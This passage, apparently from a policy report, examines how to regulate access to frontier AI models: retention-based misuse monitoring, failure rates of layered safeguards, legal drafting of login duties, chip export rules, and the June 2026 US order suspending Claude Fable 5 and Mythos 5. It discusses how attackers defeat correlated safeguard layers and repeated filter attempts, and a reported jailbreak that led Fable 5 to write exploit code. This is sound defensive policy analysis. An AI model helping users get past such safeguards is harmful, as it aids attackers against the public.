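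Monitoring requires records, and many customers don't want the provider to keep any. Banks, hospitals and law firms may have to keep their own clients' information confidential. Some had arrangements for zero data retention, under which the provider deletes requests and answers as soon as it has processed them.

Anthropic ended that option for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and retained data from their use for at least 30 days. It expected the change to be unpopular and to pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the policy led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their use of the models. Anthropic responded that some of the misuse it had seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that it could hardly detect such misuse without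 monitoring traffic.

In August, OpenAI announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing. It keeps the records on the customer's own infrastructure or, in a version still in development, on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems search the records and report to OpenAI only the type and apparent severity of the activity they find. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's staff never see the content unless the customer chooses to share it.

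Within two weeks Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, after talking to more than 100 business customers. Anthropic still retains data for 30 days by default for its Fable and Mythos models. Its *Covered Models* says that eligible customers may use the Fable models without retention for their own internal business until the new system reaches them. The classifiers continue to check every request in the meantime.

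Anthropic's change of course is good evidence for the competitive pressure that supporters of a mandate describe. The company adopted a safeguard alone, lost business and softened the rule within three months. Competition also produced a better design, since monitoring on the customer's own servers may preserve most of the safety benefit with less loss of secrecy. If a law passed in June had required providers to retain data for 30 days, it would have forbidden this design in September.

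The new systems work well when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses Marta's key, she receives the full alert and has good reason to investigate. The systems work less well when the customer is dishonest, because he won't share records that would incriminate him. OpenAI can still suspend him, but its staff must rely on a label they cannot check. If the alert is false, an honest customer may have to hand over the material she wanted to keep private to win her appeal.

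OpenAI requires some monitoring for its riskiest products. A customer with zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, Anthropic formerly excluded customers with zero retention from its verification programme. A legal minimum could likewise require monitoring of all approved users of dangerous functions, while letting customers choose who holds the records.

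### What banks' suspicious-activity reports suggest

Banks have to tell the government when their monitoring turns up something suspicious. An American bank that suspects a crime involving $5,000 or more generally has 30 days to file a suspicious-activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, and must not tell the customer about the report. FinCEN received about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 financial year.

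Few of the alerts that banks' monitoring systems produce lead to a known inquiry by law enforcement. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, published a survey of 19 institutions. In one year their systems had produced about 16 million alerts, from which staff filed some 640,000 reports. At the banks that kept track, the median share of reports that prompted a further inquiry from law enforcement was 4 per cent. If that rate held for all 19, about 26,000 reports prompted an inquiry, or roughly one for every 625 alerts.

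The banks' lobby has an interest in making the system look wasteful. Counting further inquiries misses some uses of the reports, because investigators also search the database without contacting the bank. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that 72 per cent of investigators at six federal agencies had used bank reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. A report may also help to solve a case years after a bank files it, even if it looked useless at the time.

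The follow-up rate is low partly because of incentives. A bank can pay a heavy fine for failing to report a criminal and usually pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer, so it reports in doubtful cases. AI providers would do the same under a similar rule, and they handle far more ambiguous material.

A government office that received reports from every provider could still notice when an attacker banned by Anthropic opened an account at OpenAI the next day, which providers cannot do alone. Because providers would have 30 days to file, the reports would help mostly against slow projects.

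AI providers also find it harder than banks to keep their suspicions secret. A money launderer may not learn that his bank has reported him, so investigators can watch where the money goes. An AI user who is refused or suspended knows at once that the provider has noticed something, and he can change his approach. Providers could sometimes continue the service and watch him in secret, but they would then be helping a suspected attacker.

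The banking record therefore supports a narrow reporting duty. A legislature could limit it to serious cases that a person has reviewed, such as repeated attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and require the agency to tell providers which reports proved useful.

### Why three imperfect layers may not add up

Providers often argue that their safeguards work in layers, each catching some attacks that the others miss. Suppose trained refusals miss 20 per cent of attacks, a classifier misses 5 per cent, and monitoring fails to stop 30 per cent in time. Of 1,000 attacks, 200 get past the refusals, 10 of those get past the classifier, and monitoring fails to stop 3 of those in time. The combined failure rate is 0.3 per cent, much lower than that of any single layer.

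The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, so an attack that gets past one is no more likely to get past the next. This assumption doesn't hold for a capable attacker, whose skill helps at every layer.

Suppose one expert group is responsible for 20 of the 1,000 attacks and defeats all three layers every time. The layers still miss 200, 50 and 300 of the 1,000 attacks, as before. Of the other 980 attacks, they miss 180, 30 and 280. If those failures are independent, one or two of the 980 get through all three layers, bringing the total that get through to about 22.

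| How the layers fail | Attacks that succeed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Independently | 3 |
| Together for one expert group with 20 attacks, otherwise independently | About 22 |
| Together as often as their individual records allow | 50 |

Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference between these cases. A test shows how well the layers work together only if one skilled team attacks them all at once, as a real attacker would. The count of 22 successes also understates the danger, because nearly all of them were achieved by the people able to do the most damage.

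Users can also get past a filter by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.3 per cent chance of success, someone who made 500 attempts would have about a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider permanently banned them after ten attempts, their chance would be about 3 per cent. Suspension can therefore reduce risk more than a better filter, provided that banned users can't open new accounts. Identity checks help prevent them from doing so.

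Trusted access can also make several layers fail together, because approval deliberately relaxes them at the same time. If Marta's approval switched off both the refusals and the classifier in this example, only the monitor would remain, and 300 of 1,000 attacks by an impostor with the same approval would succeed. The true effect would be smaller because real schemes keep some blocks in place for everyone. But an impostor who passes vetting still faces fewer defenses than any other attacker, so the provider should monitor approved users more closely than the public.

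## Writing the requirement into law

A legislature that wants users to log in with a passkey before they use a model's restricted hacking functions can choose among five legal forms. It can require the passkey itself, or require providers to keep impostors out and let them choose the method. It can require providers to publish a login policy and follow it. It can forbid them to sell the functions without a licence, or make them liable for damage unless they met a recognised standard. The choice determines who writes the technical detail, what an inspector must check, and how a careless provider could comply without protecting anyone.

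### One duty drafted three ways

Suppose the restricted function is writing exploits. A prescriptive clause might read:

> A provider shall not write an exploit for a user who has not logged in within the past twelve hours with a phishing-resistant, hardware-backed credential.

An inspector can test a passkey requirement in an afternoon by trying to log in with a password, and a small provider knows exactly what to buy. But a reseller could have one employee log in with a passkey each morning and then forward requests from 3,000 customers, and the provider's records would still show full compliance. They would also show full compliance if the provider's help desk replaced a lost passkey after one phone call. The drafter can close both gaps by defining "user" as the person making the request and by covering account recovery, though each change adds detail that may go out of date.

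A clause that requires an outcome is shorter:

> A provider shall ensure that people it has not approved cannot obtain exploits from its model.

Read literally, a requirement to keep out impostors would put a provider in breach whenever someone gained access with a stolen laptop, so a drafter would probably soften it to "reasonable measures" or set a tolerable failure rate. Such a rule lets providers adopt better methods as they appear. However, a provider that is bad at detecting impostors will find few of them and can truthfully report an excellent record. Regulators could instead send testers to try to gain access. If the law tolerated success in 1 per cent of attempts, about 300 attempts would have to fail in a row before the testers could be 95 per cent confident that the provider met the standard. Even then, the result would apply only to the methods they tried.

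The third version leaves the content to the provider:

> A provider shall publish a plan for authenticating users who request exploits, and shall follow it.

Requiring a provider to write a security plan and follow it costs little and gives outsiders something to compare with what the provider does. But a provider can comply by writing that it uses "authentication appropriate to the risk", which a password might satisfy. Because the regulator can punish only a gap between plan and practice, a provider takes a bigger legal risk with a precise plan than with a vague one. Those drafting the law can limit this problem by listing what the plan must specify, such as how long a session lasts, who can reset a credential and what resellers must do.

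### Licences and safe harbours

Under a licence, the provider has to satisfy an agency before it sells the function, and the agency can withdraw permission later. Licensing suits cases where the harm can't be undone, but it is slow. If a 90-day review, the length in an early draft of the June 2026 executive order, had started on Claude Fable 5's launch date, it would have kept the model off the market until September. A licence also still needs inspections, because a provider could loosen the approved configuration afterwards.

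Under liability with a safe harbour, victims can sue, but a provider that met a named standard has a defence. This approach needs no inspectors. Ohio has used it for data breaches since 2018. A business there can defend itself against certain lawsuits by showing that it reasonably followed a recognised security framework, and the state's law sets no minimum for businesses that don't want the defence. Such a defence would be worth little to an AI provider, because victims can rarely trace an attack to a model and so would bring few lawsuits.

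Different controls suit different kinds of legal requirement. Strong login is a good candidate for a prescribed method, because many people already use it and anyone can test it. A prescribed method would suit monitoring poorly, since providers redesigned theirs within three months in 2026. Requiring them to publish a plan that answers set questions would work better. Only an attack shows whether a jailbreak defence works, so the law could set a required outcome and provide funding for outsiders to test it.

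### What the frontier-model laws require

The main laws on frontier models in Europe and the United States mostly require certain outcomes and published plans. They include duties to protect model weights, but no general duty to vet a model's users.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones. Article 55 requires them to test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure, which includes protecting the weights from theft. The article does not require providers to check their customers. The European Commission could argue that a company selling exploits to anonymous buyers has failed to reduce the risk, but it would have to establish this in each case.

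The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its security measures, a signatory must state which attackers it intends to withstand, including non-state outsiders and its own insiders. It must also limit which people and software can reach the weights, and enforce those limits with multi-factor authentication. These measures concern the company's own staff and systems. The code mentions customers under its safety measures, which include limiting API access to vetted users as one example, alongside filters and training a model to refuse. A signatory can choose other measures. Meta declined to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the act still binds both.

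California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, and how they reduce catastrophic risks. The framework need not include customer checks. If a developer commits in its framework to vetting security researchers, California can penalise it for failing to do so, but a competitor that made no such commitment faces no penalty. The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

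*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach as a way out of a dilemma, since acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore makes companies produce evidence about their risks and practices that later laws can use. The American Enterprise Institute likewise favours mandated transparency as a starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The argument for starting with transparency is strong where nobody yet knows what works, but weaker for phishing-resistant login, about which there is already plenty of evidence.

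New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which also focuses on transparency and incident reporting rather than vetting users.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Duty to protect weights | Duty to vet users |
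|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Adequate security for the model and its infrastructure | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Detailed measures against outsiders and insiders | None, but vetted access is a listed option |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow practices for unreleased weights | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | None |

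Three federal bills, the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act, had not become law by December 2026. The Congress that received them ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. The federal proposals described earlier were for testing before release and a way to shut a model down, and a third is for incident reporting. A developer could do all three without knowing who its customers are.

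In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which restricted the export of weights for certain advanced closed models. The government never enforced it and formally removed it from federal rules in November 2026. The framework would have limited where a company could send its weights, rather than governing how well the company secured them.

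### Customer checks on computing power

Governments have gone further in requiring companies that rent out chips to check their customers. In October 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the United States make these companies apply know-your-customer checks to anyone renting enough computing power to develop a frontier model. The threshold would be high enough to exempt ordinary cloud customers, and the government would adjust it as technology changed. Egan and Heim also pointed out that a cloud company can cut off a renter's access at any time, which a seller cannot do once it has shipped a chip.

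California's SB 1047, a bill that preceded SB 53, included a similar check. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer renting enough capacity to train a covered model and to record the customer's business purpose. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The federal version began in January 2021, when President Trump ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers after Russian-linked operators had used hijacked cloud services in the SolarWinds break-ins (Allison and Triolo, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, 2024). President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added reports on large training runs. The Commerce Department combined both in a draft rule on 29 January 2024 (Crowell & Moring, *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, 2024).

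The draft would have required cloud companies to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and network addresses, and to try to identify the real owners of each account. It also covered resellers. When a foreign customer planned to train a large model, the cloud company would have had to report the expected computing power, the dates, and the customer's security practices and past breaches. The government could then have ordered the company to close the account of a malicious customer, or of one from a country with a record of sponsoring attacks.

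This was much broader than Egan and Heim's proposal. The training reports applied only to very large projects, but the identity checks applied to ordinary accounts too, and a provider has to check every customer to find out which ones are foreign. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), an industry group, objected that the draft had no coherent scope and didn't explain what a compliant "risk-based" programme would require. This is a common complaint about outcome duties. The group's members had an interest in avoiding the cost, but it is hard for a company to budget for a standard without knowing what it requires.

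Allison and Triolo pointed out that a cloud company can see that a customer is using thousands of chips, but would have to depend on the customer's own account of its safety tests and past breaches. The draft rule also relied on a 1970s emergency-powers law, which exposed it to a court challenge. Even so, Allison and Triolo expected final rules by the end of 2024. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was still a proposal in March 2025, and by then Trump had revoked Biden's order.

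Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the best American chips but could apparently rent them elsewhere. The National Law Review (May 2025) concluded that once the January rule was gone, no American export control would restrict renting out computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

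### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment on it. According to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

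A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The limit is 12,000,000 in "total processing performance", which the agency calculates from each chip's peak speed and the length of the numbers it works with, and adds up across chips.

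An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores 15,832. By National Law Review's count, it takes 758 to exceed the limit. At the rate of useful work assumed earlier for California's threshold, 758 H100s could train Wren, the hypothetical distilled model, in about 76 days, but would need more than ten years to reach California's 10^26 operations. The new limit therefore covers far smaller projects than the frontier-model laws are meant to cover.

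The rule measures capacity, though, and doesn't limit how long a customer can use it. A Chinese company that was the only such customer at a data centre could rent 700 H100s there without triggering the requirement. In a year, those chips could do more than two and a half times the work used to train DeepSeek-V3. The company could also try to spread its rentals over several sites. The rule partly prevents this by counting data centres together if they share work as a single pool, even if they are linked only digitally, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

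Most enforcement depends on customer checks at two levels. A dealer selling 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Osaka, for example, has to obtain evidence of the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, the law presumes that the dealer knows of a forbidden use, unless the dealer resolves the doubt before shipping. The dealer also has to keep records of these checks, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

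According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers who don't need a licence must also tell buyers that a later change of use might require one. If the Osaka centre signs a large Chinese customer next year, the centre has to apply for a licence, even if another company imported the chips. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The agency exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, if the supplier reports it.

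An access rule for AI could borrow the presumption and treat a reseller that withholds evidence of its customer checks as one that made none. Providers now often have only a reseller's word that it knows its customers. Under such a rule, the provider would have to obtain the evidence or cut the reseller off from restricted functions.

The chip rule may not survive unchanged. The agency that issued it advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, and repeated that view in 2014. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bill has not become law, and questions whether the agency has authority for every part of the rule. The agency also claims that a 2023 control already required a licence for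 chips exported to a data centre where a Chinese company would remotely use more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable".

### Why renting chips is different from querying a model

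Someone who rents chips decides what runs on them, and can train a new model or load an open-weight one with its refusals removed. The owner of the chips can limit how much computing the customer does, but may see little more than how many chips are busy. Someone who queries Claude uses Anthropic's model through Anthropic's filters, so Anthropic can judge the content of queries as well as limit their number. It can also read them if it keeps records.

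The rule's limit is also far above the computing power a criminal needs. One server with eight H100s counts for about 1 per cent of the limit, and if a model runs on such a server, a criminal can get all the attack code he wants from it. Checks on large rentals can hinder a company training or hosting a major model, but not a ransomware seller who uses one through a subscription.

The two kinds of check also cover different things. The check under the November rule covers where a company has its headquarters and who owns it, but not what an individual wants to do. The French-speaking activist who used stolen keys to attack political parties would have passed it, while a harmless Chinese translation company would fail if its rental were large enough.

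Export law has long distinguished between using software remotely and receiving it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has held that a company does not "export" software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, as long as they can't download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley judges that the new rule narrows this position but does not entirely overturn it.

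There is some overlap. According to Holland & Knight, the agency's explanation of the rule extends it to data centres whose non-Chinese customers train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them. The rule might therefore cover an AI company that served Chinese businesses from a large rented cluster in Osaka. But the amount of computing power would still trigger the rule, and the same service run from a data centre in Virginia would not be covered, because chips installed in the United States have not been exported.

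### Auditors

Whichever form a legislature chooses, somebody has to check what providers do. SB 53 makes developers describe how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit of every framework. The White House accord promises external auditors but leaves the choice to the companies. Singer and colleagues argue that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

A company can pass a security audit and be breached soon afterward. The American retailer Target passed its assessment under the card industry's security standard in September 2013. In November and December, thieves stole about 40 million of its customers' card numbers. An assessment covers the systems the assessor examined at the time, and attackers can get in through others. Target's attackers started with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor.

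Auditors may also be lenient if the companies they audit choose and pay them. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. Many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a failing plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less.

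A smokestack reading is easier to check than a company's defences against hackers, so the effect might be smaller for AI. But the incentives are the same, because a provider that picks its own auditor can drop one who reports too many problems. An access law could have the regulator assign auditors, fund them through a levy on providers, and send a second team to repeat a sample of their tests. The main obstacle is likely to be expertise, since few people can test a frontier model's cyber safeguards and many of them work for the providers or hope to.

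### Penalties

The maximum fine is much higher in the European Union than in California or New York. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million.

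A $1 million fine is small for such a company, especially if regulators catch only some violations. With a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the expected cost is $100,000, less than the salary of one security engineer. For Wren's maker, a €15 million fine would be more than a third of its $40 million annual revenue. The best legal maximum therefore depends on the company's size, even if the duty to check customers is the same for every company.

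Penalties could also follow American export law, which lets the agency impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. If the dealer's 1,000 H100s cost $30,000 each, the maximum would be $60 million. For AI, the penalty could similarly be based on what the provider earned from the restricted function during the violation, which would make it harder to profit from weak checks.

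Under the AI Act, the Commission can not only fine a provider but also require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Suspending only the affected function will often be more sensible than withdrawing the whole model. If the login for OpenAI's hacking tier is faulty, for example, a teacher who plans lessons with Astra should not lose access. A provider that reports its own failure should also receive a much smaller fine than one that hides it. Otherwise, the law would discourage providers from looking for the impostors that an outcome duty requires them to keep out.

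### Keeping the technical standard current

A statute that copied NIST's 2017 identity guidelines would have fallen well behind practice. NIST published the next major edition in 2025, while Anthropic gave its security customers about ten weeks' notice of a stricter login rule in 2026.

A US federal rule that cites an outside standard can still go out of date, because the agency has to adopt a particular edition, and later editions don't bind anyone until the agency changes its rule. This protects companies from obligations that a private committee could change suddenly, but it also keeps old methods legal.

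The card companies' arrangement was more flexible because their security council could declare that an old protocol no longer qualified as strong encryption. A legislature could similarly require logins for restricted functions to resist phishing and let an agency keep a list of methods that do. The agency would need the power to remove a broken method within days, but could give customers longer to replace one that still mostly works. Providers could use an unlisted method if an independent tester confirmed that it withstood the same attacks.

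Delegation is also risky, because the agency may become too close to the companies it regulates, or a new government may empty the list. The statute can guard against this by setting a minimum that the agency cannot lower, such as a ban on password-only logins.

### Reach across borders

A customer in France can buy access from a reseller in Singapore to a model that a Californian company runs in Ireland. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and generally requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. This gives the Commission leverage over companies that want European business, but much less over a relay operator with no European staff or bank account.

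The American chip rule regulates hardware rather than customers. It applies to covered American chips anywhere outside the United States, even when built into a foreign machine. This is possible because few companies can make such chips and American technology goes into most of them. Model weights are different because a foreign host can download an open-weight model without buying anything from the country that wants to regulate it. A country can still require its own cloud companies, app stores and payment firms to stop dealing with a provider that ignores its rule, but users can often reach the provider another way.

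In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law such as California's SB 53, but a state that added customer vetting to its AI law could expect a lawsuit claiming that it was regulating business nationwide.

Foreign governments may also object to an American rule that applies to their companies. Allison and Triolo reported such unease about the 2024 draft, especially in France, where a group of AI experts warned President Emmanuel Macron about privacy, trade secrets and American dominance. They suggested that companies report to their own governments, which could then share selected information under agreed criteria.

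Approvals for restricted functions could work in the same way. A German hospital could prove its identity and purpose to a German authority, and an American provider could accept that authority's approval without seeing the underlying documents. But an impostor would apply in whichever country had the weakest checks, just as robocallers benefit from careless telephone carriers. Countries would need to test one another's checks and stop accepting approvals from any country that kept letting impostors through.

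## The June 2026 order against foreign access to two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic that no foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a federal licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. National Law Review (2026) describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

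### From launch to recall in three days

Anthropic launched the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong filters against hacking requests, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer filters, only to a few vetted partners in Project Glasswing.

A week earlier, the White House had chosen a voluntary scheme for reviewing such models before release and disclaimed mandatory licensing, as Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release.

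At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to have a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order took effect at once and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not apply to the company's other models, including Opus 4.8.

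| Date | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch | The public | A few vetted partners |
| 12 June | First letter imposes the licence requirement | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Second letter exempts listed organisations | No customers | Listed US organisations |
| 30 June | Third letter lifts the requirement | No customers until the next day | Listed US organisations |
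| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | The public | Approved US organisations, with more to follow |

The second letter exempted the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). So the model with fewer safeguards became available again first, which makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than Fable 5's filters.

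Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). He announced this approval four weeks after the White House had disclaimed licensing.

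### How serious the weakness was

Lutnick's legal reason in his letter was that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, but he gave no facts to support this.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's view, which the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) relays in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5 that could make a cyber weapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and they reluctantly issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

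Anthropic disputed most of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening. The company called the weakness narrow and said it had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic also said the government had so far given it only spoken evidence.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, Anthropic now acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which brings its account somewhat closer to Sacks's. But the company reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small and older Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If that is right, the recall kept very little from attackers, who could have got the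 same code from Kimi.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had good reason to play the problem down. It had just filed confidentially for a public listing, and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). But it had outside support from more than 80 security executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, who signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

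Officials could not have known on the first day whether the weakness was narrow. Fable 5 shared a model with Mythos 5, so a method that exposed one hidden ability might have exposed others. For this reason, the export lawyer Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case for stopping the export first and judging the technical merits later persuasive. That is a good argument for a pause of a few days, but it gets weaker once experts have had time to investigate. It also does little to explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since the organisations approved to use it already had the abilities in question, unless officials also distrusted their foreign staff.

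Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company says the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. The fix therefore causes ordinary users a small, continuing inconvenience, although Anthropic says the weakness it closed gave attackers nothing new.

The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. Amazon's method would score close to zero on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. A regulator could use such a scale but would need to do its own scoring,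 since the companies writing the scale sell the models.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter. American export rules let BIS, the Commerce Department's export agency, privately notify one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement starts immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), officials have regularly sent such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment about specific buyers in China, and have often followed them with a public rule.

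Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other is a regulation about goods that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that public information about the models' hacking abilities gives some support to the concern about military intelligence use. But a regulation about certain countries is an odd basis for a licence requirement that also covers civilians in countries such as Norway, and the firm knows of no precedent for it.

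Both grounds require an export. Suppose a Canadian developer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code. Her question travels to a server in Virginia, which sends back a few paragraphs of text. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might claim Anthropic has exported to her: the weights, the answer, and access to the running model.

The weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's own foreign staff and not the developer in Toronto. Rozenshtein points out that those staff might include the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

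An answer does reach the user, and if it contained attack code, it might count as "technology", which the rules define as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. But most answers contain no such information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick's order applied to the models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

The remaining question is whether access counts as an export. The law treats the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to her home country, known as a deemed export. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. That fits its older advice that using software on someone else's server is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security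 Act, which would change this. The vote suggests that most members thought BIS lacked power over remote access.

The government could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, since a competitor can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions. Harvard Law Review counters that the law does not treat sharing the version of a program that a computer runs with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The distillation campaigns Anthropic has reported weaken this comparison, because they suggest that copying a model through questions is practical. But those campaigns used a very large number of questions. The danger of distillation could therefore justify a limit on heavy foreign use, but it is a poor reason to stop a developer in Toronto from asking a single question.

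The ban on ordinary foreign users affected more people than any other part of the order, but it had the weakest legal support. Rozenshtein still considers the government's authority plausible, while Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use the more orthodox method of publishing a control that describes the technical features of the models it worries about. Every developer could then check its own models against the description.

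### Why a nationality rule became a total ban

Anthropic said it shut the models down worldwide because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Email addresses and payment cards do not reveal citizenship. A network address shows roughly where a user is, but it cannot distinguish a Brazilian student in Ohio from a U.S. citizen there.

Even the companies' strictest customer checks would not have been enough to apply the order correctly. Suppose that Marta, the security consultant from the earlier examples, lives in Boston, has an Indian passport and is a permanent US resident. Her business partner is a Canadian on a work visa. Export law does not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so the order would have barred the partner but not Marta. Their passports would have shown only that both were foreign citizens, so a provider would have needed their immigration papers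 too.

Anthropic also had no time to collect such papers. It described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and checking just 100 million of them at a rate of a million a day would take more than three months. Because the company faced criminal penalties from the first evening, shutting the service was the only safe choice.

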